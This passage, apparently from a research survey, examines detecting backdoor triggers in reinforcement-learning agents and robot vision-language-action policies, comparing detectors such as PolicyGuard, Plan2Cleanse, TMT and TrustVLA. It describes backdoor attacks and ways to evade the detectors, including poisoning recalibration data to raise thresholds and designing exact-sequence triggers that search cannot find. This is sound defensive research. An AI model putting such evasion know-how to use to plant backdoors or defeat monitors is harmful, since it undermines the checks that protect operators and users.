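The single-step figures also assume that steps are independent, which is nearly always false. A robot's camera images are almost the same from one step to the next, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. Clustering helps the operator because fewer runs contain a false alarm. But the similarity between steps makes the calibration less reliable, because 49,000 steps from 98 runs carry much less information than 49,000 independent steps.

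Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem. The defender takes the highest score in each clean run and sets the threshold from these maxima, as the robot detector in *TMT* (2026) does. The false-alarm guarantee then requires the runs to be independent of one another, but it still holds when steps within a run resemble each other. This doesn't save data compared with the exact rule for single steps, because 99 runs of 500 steps contain 49,500 steps. Both methods set a high threshold, so the detector will miss weaker triggers, and it will raise some alarms later if the evidence builds up gradually.

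A defender might prefer to combine the evidence from all the steps, because many slightly unusual steps can be stronger evidence than one very unusual step. The standard method is Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with average-case conformal p-values, this test can exceed its intended false-alarm rate even if the steps are independent. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so if that set has low scores by chance, every step looks unusual at once. Their large-sample formula implies that a test of 500 steps, calibrated on 1,000 clean steps and designed for a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a rate of about 9%. With three times as many test steps as calibration steps, the rate is 20.5%. They also provide a correction.

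### Rare triggers

An attacker who wants to stay hidden will use the trigger rarely. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains it, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of 10 million inputs, 100 contain the trigger, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 clean inputs, which is about 1,050 false alarms for every true one.

In general, if a share π of inputs is triggered, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

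(1 − π)f/(πd).

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly help, since the ratio would still be about 1,000. To bring the ratio down to one, the defender would need a false-positive rate of about one in 105,000. Guaranteeing that rate at 95% confidence takes about 315,000 clean inputs, even with the exact rule.

Researchers usually test detectors on a very different mixture of clean and triggered inputs. Half of the test inputs contain a trigger in *ConfGuard* (2025), which presents a detector for language models, and in Gao and colleagues' tests of STRIP. With this even split, the detector in the example above would raise 95 true alarms for each false one. The mixture distorts overall accuracy and the share of alarms that are true, but not the detection rate or the false-positive rate.

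How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. A 1% false-positive rate may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the input to a slower, more careful check. At the same rate, operators will probably learn to ignore an alarm that stops a robot or calls a person.

The defender can also directly control the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, does this with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. But when triggers are rare, the procedure needs a very large calibration set. To flag a single input out of 100,000 while keeping the expected share of alarms that are false at 10%, it requires a p-value of at most one in a million. A conformal p-value that small requires about a million calibration inputs. The procedure also examines a whole batch of inputs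 before flagging any of them, which is too late for a monitor that has to block a harmful action.

### When normal data change

Each of these guarantees depends on future clean inputs coming from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. In practice, clean inputs change, for example when users give an agent a new kind of task. If 5% of clean inputs become unusual enough to exceed the threshold, a false-positive rate of 1% rises to about 6%. A larger calibration set from before the change would not prevent this.

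A detector can raise many more false alarms on tasks it has not learned from. *TMT* tested detectors on a simulated robot doing household tasks. When they had learned from normal runs of every task, TMT's own detector raised a false alarm in 0.6% of normal runs, and RND, a general anomaly detector, did so in 3.4%. When they had learned from only three tasks and monitored others, the rates rose to 8.6% for TMT's detector and 37.4% for RND. The new tasks were harmless, and none of these runs contained a trigger.

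The natural remedy is to recalibrate on recent data, but the defender must then know that those data are clean, which is what the detector is meant to check. An attacker who gets a triggered input into the new calibration set can raise the threshold. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, one such input is enough to hide every later triggered input that scores no higher.

### False alarms on clean models

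Most deployed models presumably have no backdoor, and every alarm on such a model is false. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) criticised the field for evaluating almost all defences only on backdoored models and not reporting false-positive rates on clean ones.

For test-time detectors, calibration can largely fix the problem. A clean input may get different scores on a clean model and a backdoored one, but the guarantees above apply to both if the defender calibrates the threshold on the deployed model. A threshold taken from another model lacks these guarantees, so its performance on clean models needs testing.

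Papers from 2025 and 2026 have only partly improved on this. TMT measured its false-alarm rates only on robot policies that contained backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did test clean models. Its detector, UNMASK, protects language models that predict many words of an answer in parallel. The false-positive rate on clean models ranged from 5.2% to 7.6%, against a target of 5%.

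This small excess is about what Wang and colleagues' calibration should produce. They set the threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts, so a new clean prompt has a 3 in 51 chance, or 5.9%, of exceeding it. The size of the calibration set is a greater concern than this average, because about one defender in nine who calibrated this way would have an actual false-positive rate above 10%.

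Clean models matter even more in model-level detection, where each one provides only a single test of the false-positive rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how further training has changed a model's weights. The researchers first measured its false-positive rate on clean models they had all trained the same way. In a later test on six clean models, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. However, with zero false alarms in only six models, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

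*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a broader set of clean models, with 18 for each combination of dataset and architecture, trained with randomly varied learning rates and batch sizes. This variety makes a detector less likely to mistake an unusual training method for a backdoor. But with only 18 models per combination, a detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of 15%.

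## How are triggers detected in reinforcement-learning agents?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high total reward. Attacks on such agents mostly use one of two kinds of trigger. An observation trigger is a pattern in what the agent observes, like the yellow square on the stop sign. The TrojDRL attack (2020) puts a small patch of pixels on the screen of an Atari game, which makes the backdoored agent play badly. An opponent-move trigger is a sequence of moves by another agent. BackdooRL (2021) uses one in games where two simulated bodies compete, for example by racing to opposite finish lines. When the opponent makes certain movements, the backdoored agent falls over and loses.

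Opponent-move triggers are hard to guess because they can contain so many numbers. In *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), triggers last 25 steps and a humanoid body takes 17 numbers at each step, so a humanoid's trigger consists of 425 numbers. Triggers can also come from an agent that isn't a game opponent. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) covers a program that runs a mobile phone network, where the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from one user's phone.

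### Why detectors for classifiers transfer badly

An image usually has one correct label, but an agent often has several good actions. When the ball in Pong is far away, it hardly matters whether the paddle moves up or down, so a change in the agent's action after the defender alters the screen is only weak evidence of a trigger. A trigger made of an opponent's moves is also spread over many steps, so the defender has no single frame to blend, blur or cover up.

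The defender also has little time. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found that a backdoored agent typically needed at least 7 bad steps in a row to fail in an Atari game and 10 in a two-player game. The loss of reward can take longer to show, and in the two-player games that Guo and colleagues studied, it became a reliable sign only after about 40 steps. A monitor that waited for poor results would therefore often raise the alarm too late.

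Some classifier methods work on observation triggers. In Guo and Huang's tests on three Atari games, STRIP, the blending detector, had an average AUROC of 0.900, the best of any method. They then replaced the learned backdoor with a hard-coded one, an "if" statement that switches to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears. STRIP's AUROC fell to 0.482, about the level of chance. Guo and Huang say that a hard-coded backdoor bypasses the learned weights, which defeats methods that reconstruct the trigger by optimisation. But STRIP doesn't reconstruct triggers. It may have failed because blending the screen with another one alters the patch, so the "if" statement no longer finds an exact match and the agent goes back to playing normally.

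### Detecting any change in the agent's world

Some researchers build detectors for anything unusual that happens to an agent after training, such as a broken sensor or a change in gravity. These detectors learn only from normal runs.

Haider and colleagues (2023) built PEDM, a "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model", in which several neural networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. The anomaly score is the prediction error. If the networks predict that a cart will be 2.2 metres along its track and it is at 2.5, the error is 0.3. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that PEDM failed on anomalies that develop over time. They added random noise to every step of a run, and at a random moment they changed how the noise at one step depended on the noise at earlier steps, without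 making it any larger. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect, since it causes the same error again and again. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself, because PEDM scores steps one at a time and each individual error looked normal.

The detector DEXTER analyzes the last ten states together. For each state variable, such as a position or a speed, it computes many statistics, including the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data at random thresholds until each point is isolated. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher anomaly scores. DEXTER then averages the scores over all the state variables.

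DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 settings with time-dependent noise. On an older benchmark, it beat PEDM on nine of ten mild anomalies, such as slightly altered actions, but PEDM did better on nine of the ten severe versions. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They also describe a variant of DEXTER that uses a statistical rule called CUSUM to accumulate the scores over a run.

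The largest comparison so far is Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. It covers fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. Their new detector, ACTI, learns one model that predicts the next state and another that works backwards from the next state to the current one. For a step from state s to state s′ under action a, it computes

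i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a),

where q_f and q_r are the probability densities under the forward and backward models. Some normal steps are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was meant to cancel out this shared difficulty. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations i lies from its average at the same point in clean runs, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

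The table shows results for seven of the fifteen detectors, averaged over four kinds of fault: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the observations, and a stuck actuator (a motor or joint that stops responding to commands).

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at a 95% detection rate | Average delay (steps) | Time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
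| ACTI without the actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Prediction error of a single model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Mahalanobis distance between states | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Divergence of nearby paths | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 14.7 |

Mittag and colleagues compared each score after a fault began with the score at the same step of a matching clean run. This matters because clean scores often drift upwards during a run. When they pretended that a fault had begun partway through entirely clean runs, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect it. Studies that compare the later part of a run with its beginning may therefore report drift as successful detection.

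Mittag and colleagues recommend using ACTI with only the forward model, because removing the backward model left the AUROC about the same and led to alarms 2.2 steps sooner. Averaging over 20 steps helped most, raising the AUROC by 0.040 for medium-severity faults. Including the actions and correcting for drift each added about 0.01.

The detection delays make the detectors look better than they are, because Mittag and colleagues set thresholds that flag about 5% of clean steps. That is 25 to 50 false alarms in a clean run of 500 to 1,000 steps. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would also raise an alarm about 20 steps after a fault, on average.

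These experiments tested faults, which change what the agent senses or how the world responds to its commands. A backdoor instead changes which actions the agent chooses, and the world responds to them as usual. For example, a humanoid whose backdoor makes it fall obeys the same physics as one that runs. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that a model of transitions may miss an agent in unfamiliar states if each step there is still predictable. A patch on the screen should cause a prediction error when it first appears, but an opponent's odd movements may not stand out, since opponents are hard to predict anyway.

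Even some faults were hard to detect. ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68 in two environments when the agent received genuine observations delayed by a few steps. Each observation was ordinary except for its timing, which can also be true of an in-distribution trigger.

### PolicyGuard: scoring the agent's behaviour

PolicyGuard scores the agent's states and actions together, which addresses this gap. Its score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from examples. For each new input, a Gaussian process gives both a prediction and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The variance is low near the examples and high far from them. With a single exact example at x₁ and the usual measure of similarity, the variance at x is

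1 − exp(−‖x − x₁‖²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The variance is about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 0.63 at ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ.

Guo and Huang first record 20,000 normal runs in an environment that they know to be clean. A recurrent network, which reads a run one step at a time, condenses the states and actions so far into a list of numbers x. The Gaussian process learns to predict the run's final reward from these lists, but the detector uses only the variance:

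U(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹ΣK⁻¹k.

Here k(x, x) is the similarity of x to itself, which is 1. The vector k contains the similarities between x and a set of reference points that summarise the clean runs. K contains the similarities among the reference points, and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the function at those points. If x is unlike every reference point, k is close to zero, so the variance is close to 1.

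The model is designed for complete runs, but a monitor has to evaluate step t before the run is over. PolicyGuard therefore builds pseudo-trajectories by attaching the ending of a recorded clean run to the real run up to step t. It computes the variance at step t with many different endings and averages the middle half of the results. Performance levelled off at around 64 endings.

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses techniques for explaining an agent's decisions to identify the trigger, then retrains the agent to remove its effect. According to Guo and Huang, SHINE can pick out the triggered steps only after a run has finished, so it can help repair an agent after an attack but cannot stop the attack as it happens.

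Guo and Huang compared these methods on three Atari games with observation triggers and four two-player games with opponent-move triggers. The table gives the average AUROC for telling triggered steps from clean ones.

| Detector | Observation trigger, learned | Observation trigger, hard-coded | Opponent-move trigger, learned | Opponent-move trigger, hard-coded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
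| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

PolicyGuard's scores are consistent across both kinds of trigger, and it works with hard-coded backdoors because it uses only behaviour. Its lowest score was 0.766, in a race between four-legged "ants". The triggered steps in these tests were the first four after the backdoor activated, and detection at that stage is early enough to prevent most losses.

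The false-positive rate is a bigger problem than one would expect from the AUROC. Against Q-Inception, a newer attack with an observation trigger, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with a false-positive rate of about 10% in both games. At that rate, a clean run of 200 steps would contain about 20 false alarms.

Most of the backdoors in these tests also made the agent fail as fast as possible, which is conspicuous. A backdoor that only made a delivery robot take a slightly worse route would give the detector much less evidence.

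#### What the theory proves

Guo and Huang support PolicyGuard with an upper bound on the variance. The bound shrinks as more clean steps accumulate near the step being tested, and with unlimited clean data, the variance of a normal step falls to zero. This suggests that false alarms will be few, as long as future normal runs resemble the recorded ones. It doesn't show that triggered steps have a high variance, which would require a lower bound.

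They also prove that triggered steps have a higher expected score than clean ones. However, the proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points than clean steps do, which is most of what a defender would want to show.

Even with that assumption, the proof has a gap, because the variance depends on direction as well as distance. For example, with ℓ = 1 and two reference points 0.5 apart where the function's values are known exactly, a point at a distance of 0.9 from both has a variance of 0.53. A point in line with them, at distances of 1.0 and 1.5, is farther from both but has a variance of 0.43. The evidence for PolicyGuard therefore comes from its experiments.

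### Searching for the trigger before use

A defender who can run the agent in a simulator can look for the trigger in advance. PolicyCleanse does this by training an opponent that moves for 10 to 40 steps, depending on the game, then stands still for 50 more. The opponent earns a reward when the agent does badly, so it learns moves that make the agent fail. If the agent collapses while the opponent stands still, the earlier moves have probably activated a backdoor.

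Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of body. They distinguished all the backdoored agents from the clean ones by repeating the search from several random starting positions. With a single starting position, accuracy was about 80% in three of the games.

Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible move by the opponent, and a path along the branches is a possible trigger. There are infinitely many moves to choose from, so the search sometimes tries a random one and otherwise picks one near the best move so far. "Near" means closer to that move than to any other that the search has tried from the same state. The search then simulates what happens and updates its estimate of how much damage the move can do:

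Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the agent's loss (the negative of its reward), s′ is the next state, and γ is now a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later losses. The maximum is over the opponent's next moves a′, so the search returns to a move if even one continuation is damaging.

#### Deciding what counts as a trigger

The search needs a rule for when a loss is large enough. For humanoids, Chen and colleagues require the agent to fall. In the phone network, another user must lose a connection that was stable. For the ants, they run 500 random sequences of moves and set the threshold for the loss at

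median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD.

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the losses from their median. If the random sequences gave losses of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 30, the median would be 10, the MAD would be 1 and the threshold would be 15.9. A threshold of four standard deviations above the mean would be 46.6, because the loss of 30 raises both the mean and the standard deviation. PolicyCleanse uses the same rule for ants, but takes its reference losses from runs against an inactive opponent.

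The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data are Gaussian. About one Gaussian value in 32,000 would exceed the threshold by chance. This is not the method's false-positive rate, because the losses may not be Gaussian and the search keeps the most damaging of the many sequences it tries. In practice, Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents.

The next table gives the share of 500 random starts from which each method found a trigger in a backdoored agent within 1,000 episodes.

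| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, backdoor activates easily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor activates sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor activates rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse is clearly better than PolicyCleanse except on the easiest phone-network backdoors. The ant backdoors are a weak test, because random moves found a trigger more than half the time.

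#### Blocking the trigger during use

While the agent runs, Plan2Cleanse checks whether each opponent move falls in a region that the search marked as dangerous. If so, it simulates about 500 short continuations with small random changes to the agent's own actions, and takes the action with the best predicted result. With the trigger present, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the improvement probably comes from planning ahead rather than removing the backdoor. The ant's win rate with replanning was 31.3%, compared with 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse. In the phone network, replanning took 26 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for that use.

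For Atari games, Plan2Cleanse divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over each in turn. It treats a square as suspicious if it is often the only one that changes the agent's action when painted over. In Pong, combining this detection method with replanning raised the average score under attack from 0.03 to 0.95, compared with 1.00 without an attack. A method that sanitises each observation scored 0.97, but it needs clean data.

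The check during use detects only triggers that the search has found. The search finds only backdoors that lower the agent's reward or cause a failure that the defender has defined. The search could miss a backdoor that made a robot finish its delivery as usual but pass a particular window on the way.

### Access and adaptive attackers

The methods differ in what the defender must have and in when they can raise an alarm.

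| Method | What the defender needs | When it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM and ACTI | Clean runs, including the actions | At each step |
| DEXTER | Clean runs, observations only | At each step, once it has ten states |
| PolicyGuard | Clean runs with actions and final rewards | At each step |
| PolicyCleanse | The agent in its environment, with rewards; its weights for the repair | Before use |
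| Plan2Cleanse | The agent in a simulator, with rewards or a definition of failure | Before use, then at each step for triggers already found |
| SHINE | Finished runs; the agent's weights for the repair | After a run |

As described here, none of the methods requires access to the agent's weights to raise an alarm, which suits a defender who has bought a finished agent. Clean runs may be harder to get. Guo and Huang acknowledge that a clean test environment may differ from the place where the agent will work, and they ran all their experiments in simulation. The results for SHINE are uncertain, since Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance on Atari games even after corresponding with its first author.

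Guo and Huang tested adaptive attackers. In two of the two-player games, the attacker chose harmful actions whose variance matched that of clean steps, then trained the agent to take them when it saw the trigger. The agent did not learn the backdoor until more than 40% of the training data was poisoned. Above that level the backdoor worked, but the agent won less often without the trigger, and its variance rose well above normal. In Breakout, another attacker designed the patch to keep the variance low. After Guo and Huang refitted PolicyGuard, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for an ordinary patch. These results are encouraging, but neither attacker trained the agent directly to keep its detection score low, as the strongest attacks on image detectors do.

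The evidence for the other methods is thinner. The Nasvytis and Mittag teams tested noise and faults, which don't adapt to a detector. Guo and colleagues concede that PolicyCleanse is sensitive to adaptive attacks, though they argue that such attacks make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice. Chen and colleagues report no test of an attacker who knows about Plan2Cleanse. Such an attacker might build a backdoor that responds only to one exact sequence of moves. The search would then have no partial successes to guide it and almost no chance of finding the right 425 numbers by luck.

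## How are triggers detected in robots and language-model agents?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Given the instruction "pick up the carrot and place it in the pot" and the current images, it returns a short series of arm movements. The robot carries them out, takes new images and queries the policy again, often dozens of times in a run. The network represents each image patch and word fragment as a list of numbers called a token, and successive layers transform these tokens.

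Users want such a policy to handle tasks it was not trained on, so a detector has to distinguish a trigger from a task that is merely unfamiliar.

Much of the evidence comes from three attacks. In BadVLA, a white patch in the image makes the robot move away from its task and fail. In GoBA, a particular box on the table makes the robot pick up and carry that box instead of the objects it was told to move. In DropVLA, a red dot in the image together with the word "carefully" in the instruction makes the robot open its gripper. GoBA is especially hard to recognise from behaviour, because each movement is ordinary and only the goal is wrong.

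### TMT: two scores from inside the policy

The detector in *TMT* combines two anomaly scores. The defender needs white-box access to the policy and clean runs from it, but no triggered examples or backdoor-free copy for comparison.

The first score measures how far the tokens entering the network lie from those of clean runs. The researchers mix clean tokens X with random noise ε to get Z = (1 − t)X + tε, where t is between 0 and 1, and train a small network f to predict ε − X from Z. At t = 0 the mixture contains no noise, so the best guess for ε is its average, zero, and the best prediction is −X. The score for a new query is

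s = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖²/(Nd).

Here N is the number of tokens, d is the length of each token, and c is the average token from the previous query, which gives the network some context. With invented numbers, a familiar token (1, 2) might produce the output (−0.9, −2.1), for a score of 0.01. An unfamiliar token (1, 5) might produce (−0.8, −3), for a score of 2.02. The method works only if f reproduces unfamiliar tokens badly. Training does not ensure this, and a network that learned to copy any input would give triggered tokens a score of zero too.

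The second score measures how the tokens change on their way through the policy. If H_ℓ is the set of tokens at layer ℓ, the change to the next layer is

Δ_ℓ = (H_ℓ₊₁ − H_ℓ)/σ_ℓ,

where σ_ℓ puts all the layers on a common scale. Another network learns from clean runs to predict Δ_ℓ from H_ℓ. The score is its squared error, averaged over the K tokens that it predicts worst. This can reveal a trigger whose tokens look ordinary at first but develop unusually in later layers.

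TMT monitors this error between only one pair of adjacent layers, and it cannot choose the pair until a suspicious run occurs. After fitting, the robot continues to work on familiar tasks until the token score flags such a run. If the prediction errors in that run are also abnormal, TMT selects the pair of layers where the error most exceeds its normal level and uses it for all later runs.

TMT takes the highest value of each score in each clean run, and raises an alarm if either score in a new run is too high compared with these maxima. The token score must exceed the 99th percentile of its clean maxima plus their median absolute deviation. For the layer-change score, the share of clean maxima at least as high as the new score must be below a cutoff.

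### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The researchers fitted the detectors on clean runs of three tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, and tested them on the others. TMT detected 100% of triggered runs for BadVLA, with false alarms in 0.57% of clean runs. It detected 83.43% for GoBA, with 8.57% false alarms, and 73.6% for DropVLA, with none. In the runs it detected, the alarm came as soon as the trigger appeared for BadVLA, an average of 0.28 queries later for GoBA, and an average of 5.68 queries later for DropVLA. By the sixth query, a robot whose gripper has opened may already have dropped what it was holding.

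The researchers also adapted older methods to robots, including the image-changing detectors STRIP and TeCo. RND, ReDiffuser, LogpZO and FIPER are anomaly and failure detectors, which warn when a robot's situation looks unlike normal operation. The table gives each detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, in per cent of runs. (TrustVLA is a rival detector for robots.)

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
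|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STRIP | 22.6 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 2.0 |
| TeCo | 0.6 / 7.7 | 5.7 / 0.9 | 6.0 / 1.6 |
| RND | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 |
| ReDiffuser | 100 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 0.3 | 22.8 / 0.0 |
| LogpZO | 0.0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 40.0 |
| FIPER | 0.0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 0.0 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| TMT | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0.0 |

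Unfamiliar tasks caused much of this failure. When the detectors learned from clean runs of every task, STRIP detected 80.4% of GoBA runs, RND detected 85.8%, and FIPER detected every DropVLA run, with false alarms in 6.9% of clean runs. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem with model-level detectors, which needed significant rework before they could be used on a different kind of AI, such as text models instead of image models.

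Some detectors ranked runs well but had thresholds that missed most triggered runs. STRIP's AUROC for GoBA on unfamiliar tasks was 0.94, so it usually ranked triggered runs above clean ones, but the threshold set on the three familiar tasks was too high to catch more than 4% of the triggered runs. FIPER had an AUROC of 0.955 for DropVLA but caught only 26%. A defender with a few clean runs of the new tasks could probably catch many of the missed runs by recalibrating the thresholds.

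FIPER's AUROC on BadVLA was 0.000, so it scored practically every triggered run lower than the clean ones. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In the backdoored robot policies it examines, the internal representations of triggered images collapse into a compact cluster next to the clean ones. A distance-based detector may score such inputs as very normal because they hardly vary and lie near the clean data. In the deeper layers, however, the policy's attention moves from the task objects to the trigger, which is a reason to look beyond the input tokens.

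#### What each score contributes

The next table gives the detection rate, in per cent, when TMT uses only one of its scores.

| Attack | Token score, familiar tasks | Layer-change score, familiar tasks | Token score, unfamiliar tasks | Layer-change score, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadVLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GoBA | 95.4 | 88.8 | 0.6 | 83.4 |
| DropVLA | 100 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 73.6 |

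On unfamiliar tasks, nearly all of TMT's success against GoBA and DropVLA comes from the layer-change score. Adding the token score didn't raise either detection rate. With it, DropVLA alarms came about half a query earlier on average, but the false-positive rate for GoBA rose from 7.43% to 8.57%.

The way TMT chooses its layers matters because no pair of layers has been chosen before the first incident, so the defender presumably has only the token score. If the first GoBA attack came during an unfamiliar task, TMT would almost certainly miss it. The published results therefore show how TMT performs after it has already processed one attack on a familiar task, although nobody had to label that run as malicious.

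#### Other policies and a real robot

TMT also detected triggers in two other VLA policies under GoBA attack. It detected 87.7% of triggered runs on π0.5 with no false alarms, and 83.3% on VLA-Adapter with false alarms in 0.7% of clean runs. The best rival detected slightly fewer in each case. FIPER detected 86.7% on π0.5, but with 8% false alarms, and ReDiffuser detected 79.7% on VLA-Adapter with 1.3%.

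In a test on a real robot arm, seeing an eggplant triggered the robot to grasp a knife instead of the carrot. The researchers fitted TMT on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms. RND did equally well despite its poor results in simulation, so this test gives little evidence about which detector is better. Zero false alarms in 60 clean runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 5%. STRIP and TeCo were too slow to include because they query the policy many times for each image.

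#### Repairing the policy

The researchers also tried to remove the backdoor. They placed the robot in pairs of matching scenes, one with the trigger and one without, and recorded what the backdoored policy did in the clean scene. They then trained a copy of the policy to take that action in both. With the trigger present, success at the original tasks rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. This repair needs scenes that contain the trigger, so the owner must first identify the trigger. An alarm from TMT shows when something went wrong, but not which object caused it.

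#### A comparison made after the fact

The researchers describe their comparison as post hoc, which suggests they settled at least part of the analysis after running the experiments. Such comparisons tend to favour the new method, because its designers have had time to adjust it to the attacks. The researchers also adapted the rival methods themselves, and most of these were never meant for backdoors in robots. Their scoring is slightly generous to every detector, since they count a triggered run as detected even if the alarm came before the trigger appeared. The people who built the three attacks weren't trying to evade TMT, which didn't exist yet.

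### TrustVLA: detecting the trigger and painting it out

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, developed another detector at about the same time, which also tries to locate the trigger. It estimates how uncertain the policy is about each patch of the image at each layer. To do this, it applies the policy's final output step to the patch's token, which gives a number for each of the V possible outputs. It exponentiates these numbers and adds them up to get the total evidence E. The uncertainty is then

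u = V/(E + 2V),

which falls from 0.5 towards 0 as the evidence grows. With V = 100, for example, E = 200 gives an uncertainty of 0.25.

In clean images, the uncertainty varies from patch to patch. When a trigger was present, the uncertainty became nearly uniform in the late layers and unusually scattered in the first. The anomaly score adds up five such statistics, and the threshold comes from clean runs.

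After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for image patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It covers small groups of these patches, up to 16 of the image's 256, and checks whether the anomaly score returns to normal. If it does, TrustVLA fills in the covered area from its surroundings and lets the robot continue. If covering any of these groups fails to return the score to normal, it reports a threat.

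Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on BadVLA and on INFUSE, an attack that still works after later training on clean data. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. Painting out the trigger raised the robot's success rate from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%, depending on the set of tasks and the attack. On a real robot, with a purple block as the trigger, success at stacking blocks rose from 1 run in 30 to 24 in 30, compared with 28 in 30 without the trigger.

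TrustVLA's results on BadVLA held up in the TMT comparison, but it failed on the other two attacks, GoBA and DropVLA. On unfamiliar tasks, it flagged 18% of triggered GoBA runs and 51% of clean ones. It still failed after learning from every task, flagging 19% of triggered runs and 22% of clean ones. DropVLA is partly outside TrustVLA's scope because half of its trigger is a word, but GoBA's trigger is a compact, visible object, the kind TrustVLA was built to detect.

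The difference probably comes from how the attacks train the policy. *BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack that first pushes the internal representations of triggered and clean images apart, then freezes this separation while training the rest of the policy on clean data. The attack therefore creates the separation that a detector measures. GoBA only adds poisoned demonstrations, from which the policy learns a coherent new task.

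Fu and colleagues' own data support this reading. They compared TrustVLA with a simple distance-based detector on two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE, and both detectors caught every triggered sample. With 40 clean samples for calibration, the false-positive rates were 2.5% for TrustVLA and 3.0% for the simple detector. With five samples, the rates were 17.2% and 37.0%. TrustVLA needs less clean data, but both attacks are easy to detect with either method.

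Fu and colleagues also trained two versions of BadVLA to imitate TrustVLA's normal readings. TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs for each version. The test was small and used an easily detected attack. Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA is robust against attackers who adapt to it.

### Triggers that pass through a language-model agent

Triggers in text are no easier to find. In tests for *AttackVLA* (2025), a language model checked a robot's written instructions for triggers, and the attack still succeeded 54.67% of the time on average.

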